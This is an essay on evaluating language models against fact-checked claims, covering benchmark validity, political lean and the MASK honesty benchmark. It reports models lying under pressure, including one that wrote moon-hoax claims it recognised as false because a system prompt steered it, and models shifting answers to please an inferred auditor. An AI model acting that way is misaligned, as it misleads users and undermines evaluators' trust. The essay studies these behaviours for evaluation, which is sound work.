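Suppose an evaluator finds that a model rejects the birthplace claim mainly because thousands of documents in its training text rebutted it. The evaluator still has to decide whether the claim belongs in the test. That depends on what the test is meant to measure, which determines whether the model's reliance on those rebuttals is a confound.

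*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts two accounts of *validity*. The first treats validity as a property of the test or its results. The second treats it as a property of the conclusion someone draws from the score, so the evaluator must first state that conclusion. The second account fits the claim about Obama's birthplace better, because a correct answer is good evidence of how the model will answer the next user who asks, but poor evidence of how it will handle next year's rumours.

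Test designers are often vague about what their tests measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. About 78 per cent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts.

### Four things a score might measure

If the target is *correctness on claims people commonly ask about*, memory of fact-checks is part of it, since users just want the right answer. But the test items must resemble users' questions, and the claims in a fact-checker's archive don't. *Fact-check?* analyses requests from January and February 2026 in which users of X asked Grok whether a post was true. Grok judged 51.4 per cent of the 19,042 posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true, whereas only about one in nine PolitiFact articles rates a claim "True" or "Mostly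 True". Grok's verdicts aren't always right, but using Perplexity's judgments on a sample as the reference gave almost the same share, 50.2 per cent.

Claims that somebody has already examined probably reach many more people, on average, than other claims, so an evaluator who left them out would lose a disproportionate share of what people see. In the same data, volunteers in X's Community Notes programme had written notes on only 15.6 per cent of the posts that users asked about, but those posts had 33.6 per cent of the likes. Notes aren't professional fact-checks, though, and likes are only a rough measure of audience.

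If an evaluation is meant to measure how well a model judges new claims, remembered verdicts distort the score, because a new claim has no verdict to remember. Remembering background facts, such as old poverty figures, is part of that ability. Bean and colleagues recommend stating what a contested target excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers does not count as reasoning. Here the evaluator could exclude recall of a verdict on the claim itself and allow the model to use any other remembered information.

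*Resistance to political slant* means applying the same standard to claims from both sides. Memory of fact-checks distorts this measurement only if it helps more on one side than the other. Lachenmaier and colleagues therefore used direct questions to measure what GPT-4o knew about each German party before comparing how often it rejected false premises. When the model had answered all the direct questions correctly, it rejected false premises most often for the far-right AfD (57 per cent), closely followed by the left-wing party Die Linke (52 per cent). This looks more like a tendency to challenge claims about controversial parties than a slant to the left. Without the direct questions, the researchers could not have told either of these apart from a difference in what the model knew.

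For *honesty*, heavy coverage is mostly an advantage. A model can contradict its belief only if it has one, and Ren and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only when the model's neutral answers are consistent. By that definition, a model that answers inconsistently about the poverty claim can't lie about it, but it can lie about Obama's birthplace because years of rebuttals have given it a consistent answer.

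### What a coverage gap shows

Suppose a model correctly judges 94 of 100 heavily fact-checked claims and 71 of 100 claims that nobody has checked. The evaluator has matched the two sets for difficulty, political lean and the share of claims that are true. Pooling the sets gives an accuracy of 82.5 per cent.

The pooled figure isn't the model's accuracy on either set, and it depends on the evaluator's decision to include equal numbers of claims from each. If one in five of the claims that users ask about is heavily checked, the model will answer about 0.2 × 94 + 0.8 × 71 = 75.6 per cent of their questions correctly. If four in five are, it will answer about 89.4 per cent correctly.

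The gap of 23 points is too large to be chance. With 100 claims in each set, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the real gap is probably between 13 and 33. The model's score on famous claims is therefore a bad estimate of its score on similar claims that nobody has checked. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

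But the gap doesn't show that fact-checks caused it, since newspapers and encyclopedias also cover famous claims more. The gap also doesn't show that the model remembered 23 answers and worked out the other 71. The model might have remembered all 94 and been able to work out 71 of them. Nothing about the gap shows that the 94 correct answers aren't knowledge, since well-read people would show a gap too.

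The matching could be imperfect too. Fact-checkers pick claims that sound wrong, so heavily checked falsehoods may just be easier to spot. Comparing two models with different training cutoffs gives an estimate of this effect. Suppose an older model, whose training ended after the events but before the fact-checks, scores 78 on the checked claims and 70 on the unchecked ones. Then about 8 points of the newer model's gap probably reflect difficulty, and the other 15 reflect text published between the two cutoffs. This assumes that the same claims are equally hard for both models, which is only roughly true.

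### Four ways to choose the items

Removing heavily fact-checked claims makes most sense when the goal is to measure how well a model judges new ones. He et al. took removal further than most. They started with 901 claims from late 2025 and kept only the 154 that none of their three similarity measures had flagged for any of the six models.

The final set has only 154 claims, so small differences in score mean very little. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 63.6 per cent and Qwen3.5 scored 62.3 per cent, a difference of two claims. The filter also made the set unusually hard. It dropped every claim for which even one model could produce much of the fact-checkers' evidence from memory, which left only claims that all six models knew little about. Older facts settle many ordinary new claims, so these scores probably understate how well the models judge new claims in general.

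The larger drawback of removing famous claims is that the test loses the claims users encounter most often. If a developer's next model began to accept the birthplace claim, a test without famous claims would not detect the change.

**Reporting scores by coverage** keeps every item. The evaluator counts the fact-checks of each claim published before the model's training cutoff and gives separate scores for claims with none, one, a few and many. Using several groups is better than dividing claims into checked and unchecked, because a model may retain little from a single fact-check. DeVerna and colleagues found models unable to reproduce most PolitiFact verdicts even though all of them were online. Counting takes work and must be repeated for a model with a later cutoff, and some groups will be small. Claims with many fact-checks also differ from the rest in other ways, so differences between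 groups do not isolate the effect of coverage.

**Matching checked with unchecked claims** removes some of those other differences, but it is laborious because the evaluator has to fact-check the unchecked claims to a professional standard. Some famous claims have no unchecked counterpart, because fact-checkers have missed few falsehoods that popular. The evaluator has to drop those claims, so the matched set no longer represents what users ask.

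Research on human subjects faces the same trade-off. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, points out that many studies balance their headlines by truth and political lean, although the headlines people actually see aren't balanced. Balancing also doesn't make a small set of headlines reliable. An earlier study using 24 balanced headlines found that Clinton supporters told true from false better than Trump supporters did. Clemm von Hohenberg drew 500 random selections of 16 headlines from the 24, keeping the balance each time, and Clinton supporters did significantly better in only 49.2 per cent of them. An evaluator who compares models on two dozen political claims similarly risks getting a result that depends on which claims were chosen.

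The alternative in that paper was to sample 80 items at random, half from Google News and half from three fact-checking sites, and measure their political lean afterwards. This design is sensible for people but would be poor for language models, because all 31 false items came from the fact-checkers' archives, while 40 of the 49 true items came from Google News. A model that had memorized many fact-checks would have had an advantage on the false items but not on most of the true ones.

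**Writing new claims that older facts decide** avoids the problem of remembered verdicts, because nobody has published verdicts on the new claims. In the poverty claim, for example, an evaluator could replace Texas and Florida with other pairs of states. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs, so the evaluator could choose a set in which about half the claims are true. Bean and colleagues mention automatically generated items like these as a way to keep a benchmark current, and recommend keeping some items unpublished. They note that models did significantly worse on newly written questions resembling GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

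Newly written claims have their own weakness because they are artificial. A real rumour has a source, often a motive, and sometimes a true detail that makes the rest believable, and the poverty claim has none of these. It also tests arithmetic and memory for statistics, so a model might reason well and still fail because it has the population of Florida wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such background knowledge separately. The evaluator could ask for the relevant figures first and take the answers into account.

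Reporting scores separately by fact-check coverage seems the best default. A reader who cares about new claims can look at the group with no fact-checks, and a reader who cares about users' questions can weight the groups by how often people ask about them. If the evaluator removes the heavily fact-checked claims, neither reader can recover the missing scores. Adding newly written claims is worthwhile when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about reasoning, and matching is worthwhile when the evaluator wants to know how much coverage itself contributes.

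### When most of the claims are false

Keeping, separating or removing heavily fact-checked claims helps little if a model can score well by always giving the same answer. Of the 154 claims in He and colleagues' final set, fact-checkers had refuted 105, supported 19 and found too little evidence to judge 30. A program that always answered "refuted" would be right 68.2 per cent of the time. All six models did worse, although they could search the web.

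| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "refuted" | 68.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62.3% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 59.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4% | 39.1% |

The constant answer ranks last on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Each F1 score combines *precision*, the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, with *recall*, the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For "refuted", the constant answer has a precision of 0.682 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.81. It never uses the other two labels, so it scores 0 on both, and its macro-F1 is about 0.27.

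He and colleagues used macro-F1 as their main measure because of this imbalance. But with only 19 supported claims, one more correct answer on a supported claim raises recall for that label by more than 5 points, compared with less than 1 point for a refuted claim. The models' ranking under macro-F1 therefore depends heavily on a few claims. Collecting more true claims would address this problem better than any formula.

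An imbalance between true and false claims can also hide the effect of coverage. Suppose that 90 of the 100 claims in each set of the invented example were false. A model that rejected every claim would score 90 per cent on both sets. It would have no coverage gap and would beat the other model's 71 per cent on the unchecked claims, without having judged any of them. On the posts that X users asked about, rejecting everything would have matched Grok's clear verdicts less than half the time. Printing the score of the best constant answer beside the models' scores is easy and would make this failure obvious.

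### Comparing falsehoods from the left and the right

A false claim is *right-coded* if it is popular on the right, like the birthplace claim, and *left-coded* if it is popular on the left, like the staging claim. When an evaluator compares how many of each a model rejects, unequal fact-checking coverage can look like a slant in the model or hide a real one.

In this invented example, fact-checkers have heavily checked 80 of the 100 right-coded falsehoods but only 30 of the 100 left-coded ones. The table shows how many falsehoods each model rejects.

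| | Right-coded, checked | Right-coded, unchecked | Right-coded total | Left-coded, checked | Left-coded, unchecked | Left-coded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 89 | 28 of 30 | 49 of 70 | 77 |
| Model B | 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 82 | 29 of 30 | 53 of 70 | 82 |

Model A rejects about 93 or 94 per cent of heavily checked falsehoods and 70 per cent of unchecked ones, whichever side they come from. Model B rejects left-coded falsehoods more often than right-coded ones in both groups, by about 9 points on the checked claims and 16 on the unchecked ones. Combining the groups changes both results, because more of the right-coded falsehoods are heavily checked and both models reject checked falsehoods more often. In the totals, Model A's rejection rate is 12 points higher for right-coded falsehoods, and Model B's is the same for both sides.

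Whether the evaluator should adjust for coverage again depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Model A does not apply a double standard, so the 12-point gap is an artefact if the evaluation is testing for one. The gap is real if the evaluation measures whether Model A protects users equally well from both sides' falsehoods, because users who ask about left-coded rumours get worse answers, whatever the cause.

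Real data raise the same difficulty. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of about 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity on X in 2025, reports that both systems rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. The posts may really have been less accurate, which would fit earlier work with professional fact-checkers. The systems could also have judged them more harshly or had access to more rebuttals of them. The ratings alone can't separate these explanations. A related problem arose in a study of people, described in Ohio State University's *conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021). Every fortnight, researchers tested 1,204 Americans on the most widely shared true and false political stories. Conservatives were more often misled, which the researchers attribute partly to the greater amount of misinformation supporting conservative positions.

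The evaluator also needs to include true claims that each side likes and true claims that each side dislikes, and to record how much fact-checkers have covered each one. Otherwise, a model that rejects all of one side's claims could appear accurate.

Another approach keeps the claim fixed, so coverage can't differ between the two sides of the comparison. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, showed models the same PolitiFact claim with different invented profiles of the person posting it. They mainly studied the poster's job. One open training recipe made models less than one percentage point more suspicious of people in lower-status jobs, and none of seven commercial models had this bias. They varied the poster's party only on politically neutral claims, because on a partisan claim a model could react to the match between the party and the claim.

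This design isolates bias about speakers very well, but it can't detect bias about content, such as a tendency to accept left-coded rumours regardless of who posts them. All the claims also came from PolitiFact's archive. A model that has memorized the verdict on a claim may be less influenced by who posted it, so the test is worth repeating on claims that nobody has checked.

### Whether training for truth produces a political lean

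A model trained to be more truthful can still lean politically, so a truthfulness score can't stand in for a neutrality score. In an early study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained *reward models*, which score texts and which developers use to steer a chatbot's training. They started from Pythia models of three sizes and trained each separately on four sets of true and false statements about science, everyday facts and similar subjects, for twelve combinations. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and larger models usually leaned further left.

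Memorized political fact-checks in those four datasets can't explain the result. Political content made up about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others, and the researchers removed what they found before training. They also tested whether the style of the statements was responsible, using a simple model based only on short sequences of words. That model showed a similar lean on one dataset but not on the other three. The reward models preferred left-leaning statements on labour unions but right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty.

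Fulay and colleagues left the cause of the lean open. Their models were small even for 2024, and most of the paired statements express political views that no fact-checker could rate, so the result doesn't show that the left is correct more often. The lean could have come from the base models' pretraining data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) gives this some support. In the open datasets it examined, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, and the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own (0.88). But that correlation covers only eight policy issues and doesn't establish a cause.

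Later papers agree that the lean exists but differ on how fixed it is. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and also found that larger models leaned further left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that such a lean is unavoidable in models trained to behave well. But the size of the lean, at least, depends on how the prompt presents the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models tested moved right when that person was presented as a conservative Republican, and those leaning furthest left moved the most.

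These studies mostly measure opinions, and a model could favour higher taxes while rejecting both sides' falsehoods equally firmly. An evaluator of factual claims therefore can't infer a double standard from a political lean, or rule one out because a model scores well on truthfulness. The audience effect could also appear in factual verdicts, so the evaluator should ask about each claim without any hint of the user's politics, then again with a hint in each direction, and report the results by how heavily the claims have been fact-checked. A test of only famous claims would miss a slant if verdicts on heavily checked claims held steady while verdicts on unchecked ones shifted towards the user's side.

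## Reading honesty scores on heavily fact-checked claims

An evaluator can score accuracy against an answer key but not honesty, because no answer key records what a model believes. Even so, for several years developers used tests with answer keys as evidence of honesty. The best known was TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Its questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions, and a model scores points by answering truthfully. As Ren and colleagues point out, Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude models described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information", which is a description of accuracy.

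TruthfulQA scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated misconceptions more often, and then rose as models grew larger still. Both changes may have had nothing to do with honesty. A model that has learned a misconception and repeats it is honest but wrong. If its successor has also learned the rebuttals, it will score higher, even if it would write a leaflet claiming that Obama was born in Kenya for anyone who asked.

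### How MASK counts a lie

The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues released in 2025, compares a model's statements with its own beliefs instead. Applied to the birthplace claim, the procedure would go like this:

1. The evaluator gives the model a *pressure prompt*, a realistic situation in which a false statement would be useful. For example, a campaign that wants voters to doubt Obama's eligibility asks for a leaflet about his origins.
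2. In separate conversations, the evaluator asks three times, in neutral words, whether Obama was born in Kenya.
3. Because this is a yes-or-no claim, the evaluator also asks two indirect questions, such as which American state holds his birth record.
4. A second language model, the judge, reads each response and records what position it takes on the claim.
5. A program compares the positions. If the neutral and indirect answers agree with one another and the leaflet contradicts them, the model has lied.

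If the leaflet avoids the subject, the program records an evasion, not a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, it records that the model has no belief, which doesn't count as a lie either.

Lying also requires an intention that the audience accept the statement as true. MASK uses situations in which the text would plausibly mislead somebody and leaves out obvious fiction, but it doesn't test for this intention in each response. As a check, the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. The automated labels also agreed with hand labels on 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150.

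The dataset has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. In the paper's main table of ten models, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. The correlation for honesty was −0.60. Ren and colleagues say in a post about the paper that other versions of their honesty measure gave weaker correlations, so they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

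The MASK dataset includes a false claim only if people widely recognise it as incorrect, and the researchers excluded newly discovered information. Many of the items therefore concern facts that the training text covers heavily, whether or not fact-checkers wrote about them. A MASK score can't show whether a model is equally honest about claims that hardly anyone has discussed.

### Results from newer models

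The models in the original paper are now old. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a replication project, describes full runs on seven newer ones. Accuracy still rose with training computation, and most of the new models fitted the old pattern for honesty, but two of the most accurate were much more honest than the trend predicted. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), most models scored around 45 per cent for honesty, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3. So a large, accurate model can score well, and the difference probably comes from how developers train it after it has learned to predict text.

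Anthropic's models improved greatly and then slipped. In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying on 73.4 per cent of examples. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page of charts from an Anthropic report of April 2026, gives 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports a lower rate for them than for the other Claude models since Mythos Preview.

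That fall occurred because Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write, when the system prompt steered it that way, that the moon landing was faked, that aliens built the pyramids, or that various stories about Denver airport were true. Few claims have been rebutted more often than the moon hoax. The model recognised in its written reasoning that the claims were false, but it complied partly because it judged the text to be "low-harm". Heavy coverage had evidently taught it the right answer, but not enough to make the model stick to it.

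Researchers have also begun to revise or supplement MASK. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* includes a variant called MASK-Rectified among its tests of behaviour. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a later dataset, Liar's Bench, which covers six scenarios. Liar's Bench includes deception by omission, which MASK deliberately leaves out, and evasion through irrelevant truths.

### Whether a recited fact-check expresses a belief

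Suppose a model, asked neutrally about Obama's birthplace, nearly recites a fact-check, saying that the claim he was born abroad is false, that Hawaii released his birth certificate, and that two newspapers announced his birth. MASK counts this answer as a belief because it is perfectly consistent, but it is harder to say whether it expresses one.

Under the *belief reading*, a model that repeats a memorized fact-check is expressing a belief it holds on authority, and it is lying if it contradicts that belief in a leaflet. We would certainly judge a press officer this way. A press officer who learned from a newspaper that Obama was born in Honolulu, and then wrote that he was born in Kenya, couldn't defend themselves by saying they never inspected the record. This reading doesn't require the model to receive testimony in the full sense, since a person can lie about something they picked up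 by accident.

On the *recital reading*, the model has only learned responses to kinds of prompt. It answers "false" to questions that combine "Obama" and "Kenya", and it writes partisan text when asked for a partisan leaflet. If it makes the Kenya claim in the leaflet, it is giving another learned response, not going against a conviction. If it repeats the fact-check there instead, this shows that the response is stable, but not that the model is sincere. A sincere speaker could make the false claim but declines to because it is false.

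MASK's consistency check doesn't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that recites a memorized fact-check, because recited answers are at least as consistent as beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the check more often, and took this as support for the idea that language models have beliefs. It may be, but larger models also memorize more, so they would also pass more often if they were reciting fact-checks.

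The written reasoning of Mythos 5.1 is better evidence for the belief reading than GPT-4o's admissions are. In that reasoning, the model weighed the falsity of the moon hoax against the instructions and the likely harm. It wouldn't use a stock phrase that way if the phrase only appeared in reply to a question. GPT-4o made its admissions when asked whether a statement about a famous claim was true, and that question could have prompted the stock reply again.

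Some support also comes from *activation steering*, in which researchers add a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) computed the pattern from the difference between honest and dishonest examples, and raised the MASK honesty of a small Llama model from 20.8 to 38.0 without retraining it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a similar method raised a larger Llama model's score from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. The answer the model gave when asked neutrally must still have been available to it under pressure, or steering could not have brought it out so often.

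The gains in the second experiment were large both on widely documented facts and on facts that the prompt itself supplied. No published rebuttal exists for a fact that appears only in a prompt, so memorized fact-checks can't explain the gain on those items. This counts against the objection that steering merely strengthens the stock response. Evaluators with the same concern can use the prompt-supplied items as a control, and the public set of 1,000 contains 274 of them. MASK includes no neutral questions about these items and assumes that the model knows what it has just read.

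### Separating a belief from a recital

The belief reading seems the better default for well-known claims, but an evaluator can test it claim by claim.

**Consequences.** Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France and so gives directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. A good question about Obama's birth likewise depends on his birthplace without stating it. For example, an evaluator could ask whether his grandparents, who lived in Honolulu in 1961, would have needed a flight to visit the newborn. For the staging claim, the evaluator could ask for advice on protecting outdoor rallies and see whether the model treats Butler as a real attack that security failed to prevent. A model that can only recite fact-checks has little to go on, because they don't usually mention these consequences. Success shows that the model uses the information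 widely, but not that the information came from a good source, since models also use planted falsehoods this way.

MASK already includes two indirect questions for each yes-or-no claim, but a language model wrote them from the claim. For a famous claim, the obvious indirect questions are the ones that fact-checks answer, such as which hospital or whose certificate was involved. A model could therefore answer all five questions from memorized fact-checks. The evaluator should compare the indirect questions with published fact-checks and replace any that overlap. Numerical claims need more care because MASK asks no indirect questions about them. A model that gives the 2020 poverty rate as 11.4 per cent three times counts as believing it, even if it can't tell whether that is more or less than one American in ten.

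"Obama was not born in Kenya" is a claim about Obama, while "Fact-checkers have rated the claim that Obama was born in Kenya false" is a claim about fact-checkers. In conversation, the second sentence often conveys the first, just as "the forecast says so" is a normal way of answering yes when someone asks if it will rain. But a speaker can also cite fact-checkers to avoid taking a position.

MASK's judge treats "some people say" as taking no clear position and "all scientific evidence indicates" as taking one. A sentence about fact-checkers falls between the two, so an evaluator needs a rule for it that applies to both sides of the comparison. Suppose the judge accepts "fact-checkers have rated it false" as a denial in the neutral answer, but treats "some researchers believe he was born in Kenya" as non-committal in the leaflet. The judge would then count a report of other people's views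 as the model's own position only in the neutral answer, and the model would not be scored as lying in the leaflet.

The simplest remedy is to ask the model what fact-checkers said about a claim and then ask whether the claim is true. This is most informative when the two answers should differ. For example, PolitiFact rated Li-Meng Yan's claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made "Pants on Fire" and later withdrew the rating. A model with its own view can describe that history accurately and then give a different answer about the virus's origin. If it can only repeat the old rating in response to both questions, the evaluator has no good reason to treat the rating as the model's belief.

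Sincerity also requires some control over what one says. To test this, an evaluator can ask for a short story, clearly labelled as alternative history, in which a character named Obama is born in Mombasa and later becomes president. A model that writes the story but keeps the Kenyan birth out of the leaflet is distinguishing fiction from deception. If it also inserts a rebuttal into the story, it may be keeping the claim out of the leaflet only by reflex. MASK excludes fictional settings because they don't elicit real lies, so the evaluator would have to add these items as a control and leave them out of the lying rate.

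### Which claims to count

Even with a sound test of belief, how famous and obscure claims compare depends on the denominator. In this invented example, a model answers 100 heavily fact-checked claims and 100 unchecked ones, all under pressure to answer falsely.

| | Claims | Model has a belief | Lies | Lies as a share of all claims | Lies as a share of believed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
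| Heavily fact-checked | 100 | 95 | 19 | 19% | 20% |
| Unchecked | 100 | 50 | 15 | 15% | 30% |

Counting every claim, the model lies more about the fact-checked ones. Counting only the claims on which it has a belief, it lies more about the unchecked ones. The two rates are linked by a simple product:

share of all claims that are lies = share of claims with a belief × share of believed claims that are lies.

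The model lies on 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 of all fact-checked claims and 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 of all unchecked claims. When it has a belief, it is one and a half times as likely to lie about an unchecked claim as about a fact-checked one. But it has beliefs about nearly twice the share of fact-checked claims, so its lie rate over all claims is higher for that group. Fact-check coverage has given the model more opportunities to lie, which the all-claims rate makes look like a greater willingness to lie.

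The same thing happens in the published data. The original paper defines *honesty score* as the share of examples on which the model did not lie, so ignorance raises it. These percentages come from the full results of Ren and colleagues, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

| Model | Accuracy | Explicitly honest | Lies | Evades or has no belief | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
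| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 |

The tiny Llama model gets the best honesty score of all the models the researchers tested, although it was explicitly honest less often than any other model in this table. In an appendix, the researchers drop the examples on which a model has no belief, and the correlation between honesty and training computation weakens but stays negative. It disappears on a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies even once in ten attempts.

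A commenter in the paper's online discussion argued for a revised score of this kind. Ren and colleagues replied that both measures are equally valid, but that they had not been sure it was fair to compare models after dropping different examples for each. An evaluator comparing two models can address this reasonable worry by using only the claims on which both have beliefs, but that isn't possible when comparing fact-checked with unchecked claims for one model. The 50 unchecked claims on which the model has a belief are probably the more familiar ones, so its lying rate on them may not hold for others it learns about later.

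For a question about honesty, I would be wrong to call either figure complete on its own, and so would any evaluator: 

the rate among believed claims measures willingness to lie, and the share of claims with a belief shows how much of the test that rate covers. The main figures to report are therefore 20 per cent of 95 and 30 per cent of 50. The all-claims rate is still useful to someone who wants to know how often this kind of pressure will produce a lie. It doesn't show how often pressure will produce a *falsehood*, because a model with no belief about an unchecked claim can assert it without lying. Readers worried about misinformation need that number as well.

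Evasions can also affect how these scores should be interpreted. Suppose the model evades on 38 of the 95 believed fact-checked claims and on 5 of the 50 believed unchecked ones. Of the remaining claims, on which it takes a position, it lies about 19 of 57 fact-checked ones and 15 of 45 unchecked ones, which is a third of each group. In this case, the model would lie less about fact-checked claims because it evades more, not because it tells the truth more often.

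With only 100 claims in each group, all of these differences could be due to chance. The margin of error is about 15 points for the 10-point gap among believed claims and about 10 points for the 4-point gap among all claims. With 1,000 claims in each group and the same rates, both gaps would be statistically significant but in opposite directions, so a larger test would still require choosing between believed claims and all claims as the denominator.

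It is often unclear which measure a published score uses. Góral and colleagues give the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B a score of 20.8, which is close to the 18.8 per cent of explicitly honest answers in the original results and far from the honesty score of 76.5 those results imply. The other steering experiment reports a baseline of 53.6 per cent, which is close to the original honesty score for that model (55.1) and far from its share of explicitly honest answers (24.7). The two papers seem to use the same word for different quantities. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, *MASK*, sensibly advises users to keep every available summary, because compressed ones may hide patterns.

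The choice matters when a developer bases a decision on the score. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post, xAI set a 50 per cent limit on dishonesty and a week later announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. In the invented example, the model would meet a 25 per cent limit on both groups if the developer counted all claims, but would exceed it on unchecked claims if the developer counted only believed ones.

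### What high and low scores support

A high score on heavily fact-checked claims supports only the conclusion that, under these kinds of pressure, the model seldom contradicted its usual answers about famous claims. This is useful to know before an election, when people will ask the model to write leaflets. If the model also passed the tests for consequences and for fiction, the evaluator can add that it was probably holding to a belief.

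The score doesn't show that the belief is correct, since a model can still follow a verdict that the fact-checker has withdrawn. It also doesn't show that the rest of the response was honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that a judge reading whole transcripts often flagged lies in ones that MASK had labelled honest, because MASK checks only one claim in each. For example, a leaflet could correctly say that Obama was born in Honolulu and then invent a Kenyan passport. The paper describes this as less of a problem for comparing models, which was MASK's main purpose.

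A high score is also a poor basis for predicting how honest a model will be in other situations. The unchecked claims in the invented example show how much a model's willingness to lie could differ even within one test. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game, and found no statistically significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, and winning takes skill as well as willingness to deceive.

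A low score supports a stronger conclusion if it comes from believed claims. On an obscure claim, a false statement under pressure may reflect confusion. But if a model answers every neutral question about the birthplace claim or the moon hoax correctly, and draws the right consequences from its answer, it can't have written the opposite out of ignorance. Heavy coverage makes these claims good tests of honesty, though poor tests of reasoning, because it rules out ignorance, the most common innocent explanation for a false statement.

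The evaluator can then say that the model will write things it can identify as false when someone gives it a reason to, but not that it deceives people on its own initiative. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) groups dishonesty under pressure with scheming. However, Mythos 5.1 was following a system prompt when it wrote about the moon landing, and a model can comply with a bad request without having a plan of its own.

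A low score on these claims is also no reason to add more fact-checks to the training text, because the model already has the right answer. Training aimed at honesty is more promising, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that such training reduced how often its model lied.
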